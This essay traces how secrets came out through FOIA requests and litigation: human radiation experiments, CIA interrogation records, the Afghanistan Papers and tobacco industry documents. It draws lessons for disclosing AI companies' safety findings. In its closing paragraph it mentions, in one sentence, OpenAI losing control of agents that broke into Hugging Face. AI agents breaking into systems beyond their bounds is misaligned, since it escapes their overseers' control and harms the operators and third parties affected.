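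By then the department was already opening its files, having begun a broad review of nuclear secrecy in May 1993. In November an aide warned Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary that the series was coming, and she added the experiments to the list of things to disclose. President Clinton appointed a committee in January 1994, and its investigators collected hundreds of thousands of pages. Their 925-page final report came out in 1995, according to the American Institute of Physics.

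Disclosures also came through Congress. In December 1993 Senator John Glenn made public an audit of 13 deliberate releases of radioactive material into the environment by nuclear sites. The public had known about one of them, the Green Run of December 1949 at the Hanford plant in Washington State, since information about it began to emerge in the mid-1980s. The public had not known about the other 12, according to IPPNW, a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

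Nearly all of these pages came from voluntary declassification rather than FOIA requests. But FOIA helped a persistent reporter, whose series pushed O'Leary to act. O'Leary's review had started before the series, so the experiments might have come out anyway, though probably later and with fewer names. The end of the Cold War and a new President, which requesters can't control, also helped.

Environmental laws passed since the 1940s generally require the government to tell the public about planned releases of radiation. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which Clinton had appointed, warned that secrecy can undermine those laws, so it was "not entirely clear" that they would prevent another Green Run. A law requiring a government AI project to disclose dangerous tests might have the same weakness if officials could classify the tests.

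### The treatment of prisoners

FOIA worked much better in the suit over prisoners held by the United States overseas after the September 11, 2001, attacks. The ACLU and several other groups asked for records in October 2003. They had received only one when they sued in New York in 2004, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Torture FOIA*. By then CBS had broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, so officials could hardly deny that there was something to find.

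Judge Alvin Hellerstein made two important early rulings. In September 2004 he gave the agencies a month to produce or identify the records. In February 2005 he ordered the CIA to search files that the agency said were exempt under a 1984 law. The law's exception for investigations of possible misconduct applied because the CIA's inspector general was investigating possible misconduct in Iraq, and the agency had already searched the files for him. By then the groups had received more than 23,000 pages, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU).

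The released records eventually totaled more than 100,000 pages. The ACLU says they show that American personnel tortured hundreds of prisoners and that senior officials devised the policy. The records also revealed disagreement between agencies, since some FBI agents had objected in writing to what they saw. Sending the request to several agencies helped, because some, such as the FBI and the State Department, had less reason than the CIA to protect the interrogators. If a government AI project shared its test reports with other departments, a requester could ask each department for them.

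Some of the most important releases depended on a change of President. In April 2009 the Obama administration published Justice Department memos that had approved the CIA's interrogation methods, including one from August 2002. The memos were at issue in the lawsuit, but no judge had ordered their release.

The groups had less success with about 2,000 photographs. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of some of them, rejecting the argument that a law enforcement exemption applied because publication might endanger soldiers in general. In October 2009 Congress passed a law that let the Defense Secretary keep such photographs secret. Hellerstein ruled in 2015 that the secretary had not properly justified withholding them, and the Pentagon released 198 in 2016, mostly close-ups of injuries, according to the ACLU. In August 2018, almost 15 years after the first request,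 the appeals court upheld the government's refusal to release the rest.

In 2005, while the suit was under way, the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations. The public knows some of the reasons because the agency later had to release papers about the destruction. The ACLU posted these papers as *Torture Documents Released 4/15/2010* (2010).

### The Afghanistan Papers

The *Washington Post* got the Afghanistan Papers from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an agency that Congress had created to look for waste and failure. From 2014 to 2018, SIGAR interviewed more than 600 people about what had gone wrong. It published several reports based on the interviews, but the *Post* wanted the interview notes.

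The Washington Post needed three years and two lawsuits to get the interview records in the "Afghanistan Papers," according to Common Dreams' *Read Every Word* (2019). In the second suit, the Post's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2018) asked for records of more than 400 interviews. The Post published the papers on December 9, 2019. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Washington Post's "Afghanistan Papers" and U.S. Policy*, counts about 1,900 pages of interview notes and transcripts, and about 190 short memos by former Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The memos came from a separate FOIA suit by the National Security Archive, a research group.

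SIGAR released the interviews while the *Post*'s litigation continued. But the agency had named only 62 of the people interviewed and blacked out the names of 366 others, the *Post* reported. The paper published without waiting for a judge to rule on the missing names. In *Setting the Record Straight on the Afghanistan Papers*, SIGAR defended the redactions, saying that witnesses often report waste or fraud only if investigators protect their identities. It also rejected as "absurd" the paper's charge that SIGAR's reports had left out the harshest criticism.

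How much the papers added is debatable. The Week's *The Afghanistan Papers were always hiding in plain sight* argues that the only major news was who had made the criticisms. That was still worth knowing, because although many people had said the war lacked a clear purpose, Douglas Lute had advised two Presidents on it. He told an interviewer that "we didn't have the foggiest notion of what we were undertaking".

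The interview records were also unclassified, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so the *Post* did not have to overcome classification, the usual obstacle in national security cases. A reporter might get similar records from a government AI project if an inspector general interviewed its testers and kept the notes unclassified. Without such an inspector, there might be no frank interviews to request.

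### What the cigarette companies knew

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in the 1950s, and for four decades the companies paid them nothing. At a 1960 trial, R.J. Reynolds persuaded a jury that it was not responsible for a smoker's lung cancer. The jury never saw a 1953 report in which one of the company's own scientists reviewed the research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and the disease.

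This example comes from *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999), written by lawyers who represented Minnesota against the tobacco industry. They are not neutral, but they cite the companies' documents by number, so readers can check them. They also quote an industry lawyer who boasted of winning cases by making opponents spend all their money. One New Jersey law firm asked to withdraw from its cases after ten years.

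Discovery produced about 1.7 million pages in the 1980s, according to *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999). In 1994 a paralegal leaked about 4,000 more, and many lawyers thought the important documents had come out.

In August 1994, Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. Brown & Williamson had previously produced 1,350 pages of documents and now had to produce more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million. The industry as a whole handed over about 35 million pages.

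The companies resisted at every stage. One fight, over their lawyers' indexes of the documents, lasted 16 months. They also claimed privilege over about 230,000 documents, too many for a judge to read. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick found enough evidence of crime or fraud to question the claims. He had the companies sort the documents into 14 categories that Minnesota's side had suggested, and a court-appointed lawyer read samples from each. The companies lost their privilege for four of the categories, which contained about 39,000 documents. The Minnesota Court of Appeals later approved this method in *State ex rel. Humphrey v. Philip Morris Inc.* (2000).

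A 1955 R.J. Reynolds report called "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies" was among the 39,000 documents. The company had described it to the court only as a scientist's report prepared to help its lawyers give advice. Minnesota's lawyers received it in April 1998, after the US Supreme Court refused to delay the handover.

The papers also support Wagner's worry that companies avoid learning about the harm they do. Philip Morris did some of its research at a laboratory in Cologne, Germany, and a note in its research director's files proposed shipping documents there. The company closed a nicotine program in 1984. A law firm's document suggests that legal advice was the reason, but the written advice it cites came a few months after the closure.

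### Why discovery was not enough

In 1997, Minnesota's lawyers could read 35 million pages that the public could not. Under a 1995 protective order, the companies could mark documents as confidential, and everything they produced went into guarded warehouses. Fitzpatrick at first planned to let the public see a document only after a lawyer had introduced it as evidence. Less than 2 percent of the documents reached the trial, according to *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco* (Carrier, 2021).

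In March 1998 Fitzpatrick agreed to open most of the collection at the cigarette companies' request. The Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* (1998) reports that the companies' executives had promised Congress they would release the less sensitive papers. The industry wanted Congress to approve a national settlement at the time, and Minnesota's attorney general called the request a public relations ploy. The order excluded trade secrets and documents that the companies still claimed were privileged.

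The case settled that May, just before it went to the jury. The settlement kept the warehouses open, lifted the protective orders on some documents and allowed the state to ask for the release of others. The judge released most of the disputed documents in November 1998, and the state appeals court upheld that decision in 2000. By then, Congress had subpoenaed about 37,000 of the formerly privileged documents and put nearly all of them online.

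A national settlement with 46 states followed in November 1998. Its text, which the Idaho Attorney General (2018) has posted, required the largest companies to:

- support lifting protective orders in the states' cases, for documents they no longer claimed were privileged or confidential
- put the documents on searchable websites until June 2010, at their own expense
- add documents they produced in later court cases about smoking and health, generally within 45 days.

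The last requirement meant that later plaintiffs added to the public archive even if their cases settled quietly. A federal judge imposed a similar duty in a racketeering case that the Justice Department won in 2006. By 2009 the companies had released about 70 million pages, according to *Open Doorway to Truth*, a review of the Minnesota case's legacy. They could still withhold whatever they claimed was privileged or a trade secret, and researchers have found gaps where documents were withheld.

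These terms existed largely because the plaintiffs were states. An attorney general can gain politically from publishing a company's secrets, whereas an injured smoker could have agreed to keep quiet in exchange for a larger payment.

States have since used the idea against the e-cigarette company Juul, which settled with six states and the District of Columbia in 2023. As a result, the University of California, San Francisco now hosts more than two million of Juul's internal documents, according to Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*. California and New Mexico, which were among those states, are now suing AI companies and could ask OpenAI or Meta for the same terms. The companies would resist strongly, since rivals could learn more from a description of how to train a model than from a cigarette maker's old marketing plans. But the tobacco settlement let companies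 withhold trade secrets, and an AI settlement could do the same while still releasing safety findings.

### Forty years or four

The table takes one record or group of records from each case.

| Record | Event to publication | Request or suit to publication | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium patients' medical files, 1945–47 | At least 46 years | 1 year, 8 months from the detailed requests | Names blacked out; reporting identified 15 of 18 patients |
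| Memo approving CIA interrogation methods, 2002 | 6 years, 8 months | 5½ years | Memo nearly complete; most photographs withheld and 92 tapes destroyed |
| Lute's interview on Afghanistan, 2015 | 4 years, 9 months | About 3 years | Most names of other interviewees withheld |
| R.J. Reynolds report on lung cancer, 1955 | 43 years | 3 years, 8 months | Millions of related pages public; some privileged papers still withheld |

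The records came out roughly two to six years after a capable requester or plaintiff began seeking them, whether the government or a company held them. The decades of delay came mostly before that. For the radiation experiments, hardly anyone outside the government knew what to ask for. The tobacco figure makes legal discovery look faster than it was, because smokers had been suing for 40 years before Minnesota did but, unlike the state, lacked the money to get the documents.

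All four cases are famous because someone uncovered the secret. Nobody can list the requests that failed to uncover something equally important, or the lawsuits that ended with a crucial memo still sealed. The typical serious secret therefore probably takes longer to come out than the table suggests, and some never do.

Even the shortest of these delays would be long for AI. Cigarettes changed little enough between 1955 and 1998 that the old research still mattered to smokers and juries. In the three years and four months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI went from selling a chatbot to losing control of agents that broke into Hugging Face. Evidence that managers had ignored their testers' warning would stay relevant longer than the test results, because the same managers might be in charge of the next model.
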